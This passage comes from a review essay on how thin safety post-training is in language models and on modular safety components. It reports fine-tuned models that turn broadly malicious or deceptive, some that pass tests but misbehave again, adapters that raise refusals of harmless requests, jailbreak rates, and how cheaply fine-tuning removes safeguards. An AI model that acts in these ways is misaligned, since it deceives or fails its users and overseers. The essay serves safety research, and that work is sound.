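Reaching a base model's best score could take far more bits. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for its best score on mathematics and 25 million (about 3 megabytes) for its best score on instruction following. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, kept improving on mathematics until the program reached 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per parameter, so the program amounts to a complete set of new weights.

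The gigabyte figure is probably far above the true minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of their mathematics training data at about 30 million bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the fine-tuning should produce much the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. All their figures are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

After post-training, SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B no longer gained much from programs above about 10,000 bits. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics for SmolLM3 and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. Part of this may reflect familiarity, since both models had been post-trained on the training data for these two tests.

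Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 trained parameters seems less mysterious given that they started from a model that had already been through post-training. So their 26 bytes measure only the change still needed after that. On harder mathematics tests, the same method kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

These results are evidence both for and against the thin-module argument. In its favor, a few hundred bytes can bring out abilities that a model could only have acquired in pretraining. But post-training also did something that short programs could not do for the base model. If post-training only chose a format, a brief prompt should have achieved about the same.

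A rough calculation shows how much post-training might have contributed. One way to adapt the base model is to apply all of post-training and then run the short program for the finished model. The information in post-training must therefore be at least the difference between the two minimum lengths, apart from a small constant. For Olmo3-7B on mathematics that would be

5,000,000 − 10,000 ≈ 5 million bits

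or a little over 600 kilobytes. This isn't a firm lower limit, because 5 million bits is only the shortest length anyone found. Even taken at face value it is small beside a model that occupies about 14 gigabytes. So post-training could be thin in bits and still be much more than a matter of style.

Safety was not among the tasks, and it may differ from them. This framework averages the score over a fixed set of likely inputs. A mathematics assistant that fails on one problem in fifty is useful, but someone trying to misuse a model will look for the one request in fifty that works. A program that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests could be very short, as URIAL suggests, but one that also resists people who adapt their requests could be much longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to dangerous abilities, to see how much easier a harmful task would become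 if a model's weights were released.

### Small changes with broad effects

A small amount of training can also change a model's behavior well beyond what the data seem to cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, and some of those answers called for the eradication of humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

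Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. That rules out the simplest explanation, that bad data remove a thin layer of safety training and expose worse behavior underneath.

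To trace the effect inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that had become more active after training on bad advice. The feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly was one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

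Reinforcement learning on bad advice had the same effect. A reward is a single number per answer, which is far too little information to describe a villain in detail. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds support for this. It used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly the model would answer them afterward, and this worked even with activations from the base model.

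Very small adapters are enough to produce the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an earlier set-up that does so with one rank-one adapter in a 14-billion-parameter model, though it questions how robust the phenomenon is. Drake and Eberstadt, who compared adapters with full fine-tuning, also varied the rank of the adapters they trained on insecure code.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Rate of insecure code |
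|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The lowest-rank adapter spread misalignment the furthest and taught the intended habit least. These figures come from one training run per rank, and rank may not be the whole cause, since the larger adapters also fitted the training data better. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from the same family, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the greater spread at low rank is a result about one model and shouldn't be assumed to hold for others.

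The newest comparison covers more models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained rank-32 adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they compared its rate before fine-tuning, r, with its rate afterwards, r′:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

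If a model deceives in half of the tests before fine-tuning and three-quarters afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the possible increase. The average shift over all behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Training on good answers to the same prompts produced shifts close to zero.

The two most recent models shifted least, but this may not mean that developers have learned to prevent the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design in which the adapters reached the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that this limited the adapters' effect. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425.

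Averages routinely hide such differences. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual short test for emergent misalignment, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Testing a supposedly small change with a handful of questions could easily miss its effects.

An adapter that causes emergent misalignment is thin and easy to remove, but it badly fails the test of independent adjustment, because turning it up changes the model's attitude to people as well as its code. Correcting the damage also takes little training. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. However, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, and models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again in particular contexts.

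### Honesty, judgement and character

The "toxic persona" feature suggests that a model's character might be as thin as refusal, in the sense that a single direction can change it. But as with refusal, the direction may only trigger something much larger, in this case everything the model has learned about how villains talk.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) made the most direct attempt to put good character into a small component. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and conversations in which an AI follows Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then trained rank-4 adapters on these texts, which contained no harmful requests. To remove effects of style, they trained a second set of adapters on similar texts about careful work, without the ethical content, and subtracted it from the first. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the result had about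 426,000 numbers.

These adapters, trained on a base model, also worked in the finished assistant. They raised the rate at which it resisted multi-turn jailbreaks by about 30 percentage points. In simulated office tasks that gave the model a motive to leak embarrassing information, they almost eliminated the leaks. A prompt summarising the constitution was less effective at both, and had no significant effect on a separate set of misalignment tests. Lowet and Kurzeja infer that following a constitution is "low-dimensional", like refusal.

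That inference may be too strong. On the separate misalignment tests, pushing the model along its refusal direction also produced large improvements, so those tests may partly reward caution. The adapters did beat the refusal direction in the office tasks, which is better evidence that they captured something other than caution. But they also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and lowered its scores in coding and tool use. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and all of the finished assistants had already learned some good behaviour from their developers. The experiments therefore show that a small adapter can improve a model's conduct, but not that all of its good conduct would fit in one.

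The evidence on honesty is mostly about what a model represents rather than what it says. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements barely changes in post-training, but they used simple claims, such as which country a city is in. They also copied activations between base models and assistants. The base model's representations of facts nearly always worked in the assistant, but the assistant's often failed in the base model, so post-training had developed some new ones. These experiments don't test whether a model asserts statements it represents as false.

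The behavioural results are less reassuring. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, deception increased in every model and was the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets. A model's honesty can evidently change a great deal while its internal representation of what is true stays much the same, so a stable truthfulness direction does not guarantee an honest model. This resembles the gap between recognising harm and refusing.

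Judgement looks the least thin of the three, at least in how much data it needs. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 with harmful or offensive requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. In the experiments on reasoning models described earlier, ten examples were likewise enough to teach a model to refuse, but not enough to teach it when to refuse.

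Task complexity could be used to measure whether the rest of post-training is as thin as refusal. Researchers could test a model on refusing disguised harmful requests, answering alarming but harmless ones, and admitting what it doesn't know, then look for the shortest program that gets the same base model to a high score on each. If these abilities took megabytes and plain refusal took a few hundred bytes, the thinness of refusal would be weak evidence about the rest of alignment.

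## Safety modules built on purpose

A rank-one weight change can be enough to make a model refuse, so the hard part of building a safety component is connecting it to the rest of the model, not keeping it small. The component needs information about the request, has to change some replies without affecting others, and ideally keeps working after someone retrains the rest of the model. Recent designs connect it at different points, from the text a model writes to the weights of its middle layers.

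### A small model that supplies the words

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) connects a large base model to a small fine-tuned assistant through text alone, with no further training. The base model writes the answer, but whenever the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests), the assistant writes the next word and then the base model continues. The assistant's only input is the text so far.

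The threshold works because base models tend to be unsure at the positions where post-training matters. Fei and colleagues compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on school mathematics. They called a position "alignment-related" if the chat model's preferred token was not among the base model's top three. With a threshold of 0.5, the base model was unsure at 11% of all positions, and these included over 80% of the alignment-related positions.

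The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, 50 of them alignment-related. The base model would have low confidence at about 110 positions, including at least 40 of the 50. At the remaining 70 or so, the chat model's choice is among the base model's top three, so letting the small model choose those tokens probably changes little.

On 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, Llama-2-70b averaged 33.8% alone and Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 42.5%. Together they reached 57.9%, slightly above the 56.7% of Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant. For Gemma 2, the combination reached 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for Google's assistant. The most striking gain was on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, where the large Gemma base model solved 6.7%, its small helper 4.7%, and the pair 86%. The large model evidently already had the ability and needed only a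 few words to start using it.

The evidence on safety is more limited. GPT-4o graded answers to a set of safety-related prompts, and the nudged models did about as well as the ordinary assistants. However, the base model's uncertainty triggers the small model, whether or not the answer is harmful. If the base model has started a harmful answer and is confident about how it continues, the small model may not intervene at all.

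Nudging does best on the transfer test. Llama-2-7b-chat can guide Gemma-2-27b, a base model from another company, and the pair solved 65.3% of the school mathematics problems. Fei and colleagues compare this with Llama-2-70b-chat, which solved 48.5%, but Gemma's own post-trained version solves 85.4%, so the Llama helper recovers only part of what post-training adds. Later training of the base model can't alter the helper, although it can change when the base model is uncertain. Nudging fails the most useful version of the removal test because removing the helper removes instruction-following as well as refusals. For the same reason, the threshold can't adjust safety separately.

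### A side network with a dial

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper by Apple researchers presented at ICLR 2026, describes a component that carries only safety. A small side network runs next to a frozen base model. It reads the base model's activations at every layer but never changes them, and it computes its own scores for the next token. The prediction mixes the two sets of scores:

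probabilities = softmax[ λ × (base scores) + (1 − λ) × (adapter scores) ]

Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a score of 3 and "I", the start of "I cannot", a score of 1, while the adapter gives them 0 and 4. If we ignore all other words, the probability of "I" is 12% at λ = 1, where the adapter has no effect. It rises to 73% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0.

The Apple researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, and used DPO to train every version on the same preference data. They measured conversational ability with MT-Bench and safety with StrongREJECT, which scores how much specific and convincing help a model gives with forbidden requests.

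| Method | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 93% | 90% | None |
| Side network | 45% | 91% | Under 1% |
| Copied layers | 86% | 92% | About 6% |
| Side network with a switch | 93% | 98% | Under 2% |
| Copied layers with a switch | 83% | About 100% | Under 8% |

The plain side network was too small to generate good text, and giving it more weight than in the table quickly degraded conversation quality. The "copied layers" version duplicates the base model's last two layers and trains only the copies, which brought its performance close to that of ordinary LoRA. The switch is a second adapter, a classifier that takes the same activations as input and sets λ to 1 for requests it classifies as safe.

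The 93% for the switched side network may overstate its safety, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful replies. Once the switch detects an unsafe request, the side network takes over completely, and it writes worst in that setting. Some of its replies may therefore be poor answers rather than refusals. The 83% for the copied layers is probably a cleaner measure of safety.

Separate weights may also account for less of the eight points saved on MT-Bench than they seem to. An operator could use the same classifier to load an ordinary LoRA adapter only for suspicious requests, which would probably avoid most of the loss, though the experiments don't test this. One clear benefit of separate weights is that conditional safety requires less computation, because an ordinary adapter changes the activations and the model would have to process the request again.

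These adapters pass the removal test exactly, since setting λ to 1 restores the base model. They nearly pass the adjustment test when the classifier is accurate, because λ then changes only the replies to unsafe requests. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* doesn't test transfer or protection. Both are doubtful, because the adapter learns to read one model's activations, and retraining that model would change those activations.

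### Repairing a model after someone retrains it

Protection matters most to companies that repeatedly fine-tune an open model, which loses some refusals each time. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) build an adapter that such a company can add back after every round. They train a LoRA adapter on a copy of a safe model whose refusals have been weakened, so that the copy imitates the safe model on harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. They keep the adapter's changes only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. For Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 70% of the changes worked best.

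The adapter then stays frozen. For a newly fine-tuned model, the only thing left to train is one strength α per layer:

new weights = W + α × ΔW

Each α starts at 1 and is tuned on a small amount of safety data. For a model with 28 layers, that means learning about 20 numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. Fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful replies from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. The reduction ranged from 21.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. Average task accuracy went from 90.06% to 90.12%, but this includes an outlier, a rise of almost six points in one model. In the other cases, average accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point.

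Nearly all of the benefit came before any recalibration. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful replies fell from 49.6% to 36.0% with every α left at 1, and to 34.6% after recalibration. The same adapter therefore works across tasks almost unchanged. The absolute rates are less reliable because they depend heavily on the grader. A small moderation model classed about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's replies as harmful, while a newer general model found 80 harmful replies in 2,400 (about 3%), and 11 after the repair.

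*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* describes a purer test of transfer, because it moves only the refusal direction. The method, SPECTRA, starts with a safe model and a descendant that someone has fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. It calculates a change to the descendant's weights from the original model's refusal direction r̂, with no training at all. For a layer's output h, the effect is

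h′ = h + β r̂, with β = α × (r̂ · Πh)

Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the change. If α is 0.5 and the part Π keeps from a harmful request's activation has a component of 4 along r̂, the change adds 2 along r̂. For a harmless request with a component of 0.2, it adds only 0.1.

The factor Π is meant to limit mistaken refusals, the main drawback of strengthening a refusal direction. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, SPECTRA raised mistaken refusals by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 94 points for adding a refusal direction directly to the activations. This test did not cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are harder to handle correctly.

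Adding the original model's direction repaired the descendant better than adding the descendant's own. Before the repair, text optimised to defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time against a medical version of Llama-2. In a simpler version of the method without Π, adding the original direction cut this to 4%, while adding the descendant's own direction at the same layer cut it only to 25%. The researchers traced part of the damage to earlier layers, so the repair compensates for the weaker signal they send rather than undoing a change in the repaired layer itself. The original direction also distinguished harmful requests more sharply at the last token of the prompt.

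After the repair, harmful replies in each model's specialist field fell from an average of 29.2% to 7.5% across five fine-tuned models. For a finance version of Gemma 2, the rate fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, though accuracy on one reading test also fell by five points. For a finance version of Llama-2, it fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and two of the four kinds of attack that had worked before still worked just as well.

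Both methods transfer from a model to its own descendants, which is a limited test. SafeGene needs a compatible architecture, and SPECTRA needs separate settings for each descendant. Later training can weaken either component, so in practice keeping a model protected means applying the repair again. Both papers compare their methods with other repairs, but not with the obvious alternative of ordinary safety fine-tuning on the damaged model.

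### One adapter per harm, or per customer

Policies change more often for some harms than for others, which is a reason to divide the safety component by type of harm. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) train six adapters to rewrite harmful replies, one each for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and a general category. A seventh adapter, the router, selects which of the six to use, or leaves the reply unchanged if it detects no harm.

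The adapters act after the base model has finished. An ordinary LoRA adapter would have to process the whole conversation again, because it changes how the model reads every token. Campbell and colleagues use a variant called Activated LoRA, which changes the weights only for tokens after a trigger phrase. The adapters can therefore reuse the base model's stored calculations, so a correction starts after the same delay however long the conversation is.

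The router worked well on IBM's Granite 3.3 models, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 80% on three datasets. The correcting adapters are less convincing, because Granite models without them did about as well when simply prompted to correct the reply, as judged by other models. The models could already rewrite harmful answers, and the adapters mostly make that ability more convenient to use.

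An operator can remove a corrector without touching the base model, though adding or removing one requires some retraining of the router. The system has no setting for correction strength and handles only one kind of harm per reply. The correctors can check another model's text, but they lose their speed advantage when they do. Campbell and colleagues compared their system with prompted models, not with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

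PALETTE, Tan and colleagues' scheme for verified professionals, divides the problem by customer instead. Each adapter changes a single layer and relaxes refusals in one field, while the refusals stay in the base model's shared weights. The adapter is trained to permit requests in the authorised field and to reproduce the model's original activations on everything else.

The separation between fields is good but incomplete. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B on expert questions in three fields and on general harmful requests.

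| Field authorised | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Authorising chemistry weakened refusals in biology by 18 percentage points, and authorising cybersecurity weakened refusals of general harmful requests by 14. This leakage gets worse if the training data leave out examples from closely related fields, because the adapter learns the limits of its own field only where the examples show them. In another test, the refusal rate in a neighbouring category was 85.7% with such borderline examples and 63.2% without them.

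A customer with several authorisations gets several adapters, which the provider adds together. Let ε be the size of the change that each of the other adapters makes to an activation h outside its own field. The total interference in one weight matrix is at most their sum:

interference ≤ ε₁(h) + ε₂(h) + …

If five adapters each shift an activation by up to 0.02, together they could shift it by up to 0.1. Tan and colleagues note that the interference may not vanish, that overlapping fields may violate the assumption that ε is small, and that the bound doesn't cover the behaviour of the whole model. Closely related fields or conflicting preferences may need an extra method for resolving conflicts.

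Tan and colleagues expect such adapters to make safety policies easier to audit, reverse and update. The claim about reversing is the best supported, because removing the adapter brings back the original refusals. Auditing takes more than reading an adapter's documentation, because an adapter documented as "chemistry" also changes answers about biology, and a provider would have to test every combination it offers. They also compared PALETTE with ordinary fine-tuning for the same purpose. Fine-tuning cut the model's average score on knowledge and mathematics from 69.8% to about 30%, while PALETTE kept it above 69%. A drop that large suggests that the fine-tuning was also poorly tuned.

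### Writing the decision down

In ShallowDefend, Ma and colleagues train the model to write a short assessment and a "refuse" or "comply" label before it replies. This makes the early decision explicit but does not separate it from the rest of the model. An operator can unload the rank-32 LoRA adapter used in the training, but the adapter modifies every layer.

Unlike most of the other teams, Ma and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table shows the average share of safe replies in conversations that build up to a harmful request.

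| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 59.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 80.2% |
| ShallowDefend, reward for the correct label | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| ShallowDefend, reward from a judge model | 92.9% | 87.6% |

General ability stayed within a point of the original model's. The lead comes partly from refusing more readily. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the label-trained Qwen model refused 56.8%, compared with 15.6% before training and 39.4% after DPO.

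When Ma and colleagues trained a version without the label but kept the written assessment, safety fell on every test, and the model did worse against human attackers than with no defence at all. Leaving out the assessment and keeping the label did much less damage. So the assessment helped little unless it ended in a definite label.

However, the label is only part of the mechanism. Changing "refuse" to "comply" brought back the behaviour of the untrained model in models that had only received the instructions, but the trained models stayed far safer, and one Llama version hardly changed. Training had also altered the reply that follows the label. Operators can therefore use the label to make a model refuse, but they can't reliably use it to make a trained model comply. The protection also weakens if harmful text follows a "refuse" label, gradually in Llama and quickly in Qwen, so the early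 decision is still shallow. Ma and colleagues don't test whether the protection survives later fine-tuning on other tasks, and each new model needs its own training.

### Comparing the designs

The safety figures in the table come from different tests and can't be ranked against each other.

| Design | Base models | Safety gain | Utility cost | Limits on transfer | Compared with ordinary fine-tuning? |
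|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | Llama-2, Gemma 2, OLMo | Close to finished assistants | From 4 points worse to 2 better than the assistants | Works across families, with some loss | Yes |
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | Zephyr-7B | StrongREJECT score down 83% to 93% with the switch | 0% to 2% of MT-Bench score | Tied to one model's activations, untested elsewhere | Yes, with LoRA only |
| SafeGene | Qwen, GLM, Llama-3 | Harmful replies from 39.9% to 28.4% | Almost none on four classification tasks | Same architecture only | No |
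| Router and correctors | Granite 3.3 | Similar to prompting the same model | Base model unchanged, but corrections may be less relevant | Slower on other models' text | No |
| PALETTE | Llama, Qwen | None intended; relaxes one field and mostly keeps other refusals | Under 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B | One set of adapters per model | Yes, for relaxing refusals |
| SPECTRA | Llama-2, Gemma 2 | Harmful replies in specialist fields from 29.2% to 7.5% | Usually small, up to 5 points on one test | Descendants of the same model | No |
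| ShallowDefend | Llama-3.1, Qwen3 | Safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% (Llama) | More refusals of harmless requests | New training for each model | Yes |

Nudging, the only design that works across model families, connects its parts through words. Any two models that read English can exchange words, whereas activations are usable only by the model that produced them and perhaps by its close relatives. But words carry little information about why a model is about to produce a particular output. Adapters that read activations get that information, which is why they can be so small, though each depends on one particular model.

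None of the designs passes all four separability tests. Almost all the components are easy to remove, because their builders kept them in a separate file or model. Protection is the least tested of the four. Except for the two repair methods, which have to be reapplied after each round of retraining, nobody retrained the base model on new tasks and checked whether the component still worked.

### Where the judgement of harm comes from

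A safety module could have its own weights and still depend on the base model to recognise harm. The Apple researchers measured this dependence by building classifiers around Qwen2.5-7B in several ways. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a bad example above a good one.

| Classifier | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Errors in summaries | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
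| Separate model, 25 million parameters | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | Under 1% |
| Linear probe on the base model's activations | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Under 1% |
| Side network reading the activations | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Under 1% |
| Separate model, 7 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 100% |

The side network and the small separate model are the same size, so the difference in their performance shows what the base model contributes. The difference is large for spotting errors in summaries, which requires understanding two texts, and small for spotting unsafe requests. But the separate model isn't fully independent of the base model, because it started as a compressed copy of it.

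The repair methods depend on the base model even more. SPECTRA multiplies a refusal signal that is already present, so if a fine-tuned model produced no such signal for some request, β would be zero and the repair would do nothing. SafeGene adds its changes to the middle of a network whose other layers still have to interpret the request. PALETTE relies on the base model to distinguish chemistry from biology, and its leakage is greatest between fields that the model presumably represents in similar ways. ShallowDefend's instructions alone raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies from 46.1% to 71.8% before any training, which means the model already had much of the judgement it needed.

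Nudging relies least on the base model's understanding of harm, since the small assistant determines whether a refusal begins. But the base model determines when the small assistant is called, and it writes most of what follows. The small assistant also gained its understanding of harm from its own pretraining, so this design moves the judgement to another model rather than building it into a thin component.

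A separate filter does not rely on the guarded model at all. On the unsafe requests in these tests, a model with 25 million parameters did as well as one with 7 billion, so a separate filter can be small when the harm is fairly plain. On the summaries, the separate classifier had to be as large as the model it was checking to match the side network.

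## What thin fine-tuning implies for modular and integrated designs

Suppose a company learns that its assistant is too willing to help people forge medical certificates. It wants the assistant to refuse within a week, which isn't long enough to retest coding, translation and everything else. If safety fine-tuning is thin, that should help the company decide how to make the change, but people have drawn at least four conclusions from thinness: that a separate module gives up nothing, that a separate module makes an existing add-on visible, that thinness is a defect to repair, and that thinness has little to do with the choice between modular and integrated designs.

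### A module gives up nothing

Monolithic fine-tuning is harder to undo than a module, so it needs an advantage that justifies this. The obvious one would be integration, meaning that the model uses everything else it knows to stay safe as it writes. But ordinary safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply and makes the model refuse more reliably when it recognises harm. If such training never achieved integration, replacing it with a module that does the same job would not make safety less integrated.

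This is plausible for plain refusals, but less so for policies that require subtler behavior. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training that rewards a model for its reply instead of for sorting requests into allowed and forbidden. The reward falls with the severity of any unsafe content and rises with helpfulness, including indirect help. A model trained this way could explain how sick notes work and how to ask a doctor for one, but decline to write a fake. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than the earlier o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and substantially more helpful.

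A component that only switches between refusing and complying could not give partial help. Li and Kim found that most neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat serve both safety and utility, and some of that overlap may make partial help possible. The overlap could also be an accident of training, since it doesn't by itself show that the two functions interact usefully.

The OpenAI result supports training for safety and helpfulness together, but the two don't have to share weights. A developer could train an adapter with the same reward. Nobody seems to have compared such an adapter with integrated training, so the claim that a module works just as well is untested for partial help. A small adapter is probably enough if the company wants a flat refusal to forge certificates. For the more helpful answer, the module has to influence the whole reply, and the company has to check the quality of those replies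 as well as the refusals.

### A module makes the add-on visible

There is also a practical argument for modules. If post-training adds something small, it is easier to manage in a separate file than spread over billions of weights. Developers can compare versions of the file, test each one and go back to the old one if an update causes problems.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, built roughly what the company needs. Their patch is 50 learned vectors that the operator places before every input, like a system prompt made of numbers instead of words. For Llama-2-7B, the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model. They trained it to imitate a safer reference model, first by copying that model's answers and then through DPO, with the safer model's answers as the preferred ones. Training took 1.7 hours and reduced toxicity by 69%. A LoRA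 adapter with about 200 times as many numbers took 2.3 hours to train and reduced toxicity by 73%.

So the company could easily meet its deadline, but problems would begin with the next patch. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias, then tried several ways of combining them. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Patch on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | Gender-bias score |
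|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| New bias patch added to the frozen toxicity patch | 83% | 0.15 |
| Toxicity patch trained further on bias | 58% | 0.03 |

In the last two rows, the researchers mixed toxicity examples into the bias training to limit forgetting. Adding a bias patch still nearly doubled the toxic rate, although the toxicity patch was frozen. A version history would show that only the bias patch was new, not that the model had become more toxic, so the company would still have to rerun the tests for every earlier patch.

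An external filter confines the change better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents models that check whether a message complies with a written policy, and recommends them for new or changing harms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that developers can update the policy quickly because they supply it when the model runs, not during training. The company would add a paragraph about medical certificates to the policy. The assistant's weights and its answers to requests that pass the filter would stay the same, so the company wouldn't need to retest the assistant's coding ability. It would only have to check which messages the filter now stops.

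That check should cover the old policies too, because a new paragraph might change how the filter applies them. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal test in which the filter receives several policies at once, and a judgment counts as correct only if it is right under all of them. The filters did better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, despite their small size.

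### Served and downloadable models

One objection to a modular design is that people outside the company can remove the module too. This matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, than for served models, which run on the provider's computers and normally let users see only the answers.

The objection is serious for downloadable models. Anyone with the weights can trivially disable add-on safeguards such as guard models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the spread of copies cannot be reversed. The company could publish its new certificate policy as a patch, but installing it would be voluntary, and forgers would not install it.

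But safety training in the shared weights is almost as easy to remove as a module. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo even techniques designed to resist tampering. The Singapore document gives a slightly more optimistic assessment, in which the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. So a downloadable model loses little protection against a determined attacker if its safety training is in a module instead.

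A modular design may lose more protection against casual misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and deleting a file requires less skill and incentive than fine-tuning a model. The same report warns that attackers can study a downloadable model to find weaknesses in similar models that companies serve, so a company that publishes one version of its model and serves another can't treat the two as unrelated.

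Offering a model only through a hosted service doesn't protect its safety training if customers can fine-tune it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. A separate safety module could help because the provider can detach it during the customer's fine-tuning and reattach it afterwards. The provider would still have to test the combination.

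For a served model, then, easy reversal is mostly an advantage, because the provider decides what to reverse.

### Building safety in during pretraining

Because the safety regions they found were small, Wei and colleagues propose integrating safety with utility so that the safety-critical parts are hard to isolate. This is the opposite of a modular design, which isolates those parts on purpose.

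One way to integrate safety is to start in pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each segment safe or unsafe, and inserted the label after the segment. After an unsafe label they also inserted the end-of-document marker, so that the model would learn to stop there. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned it on answers containing the same kind of labels.

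They also trained models with labels in only one stage or in neither, to find out which stage mattered. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful when the reply began with harmful text, and when the request included text optimised to defeat refusals.

| Stages with safety labels | Harmful beginning | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
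| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Labels in pretraining helped only if post-training used them too, but then they more than halved the remaining failures. The model with labels in both stages also caught 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the model with labels only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Its average score on six tests of general ability was 46.8%, compared with 47.6% for the model without labels.

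The benefit of safety pretraining shrank when the provider lost control of the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each reply with a safety judgment. With these measures, the rate of harmful replies was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Safety from pretraining therefore didn't survive harmful fine-tuning of downloadable weights, the setting where it would be most valuable. It did help for a served model, where a provider can also keep a module in place.

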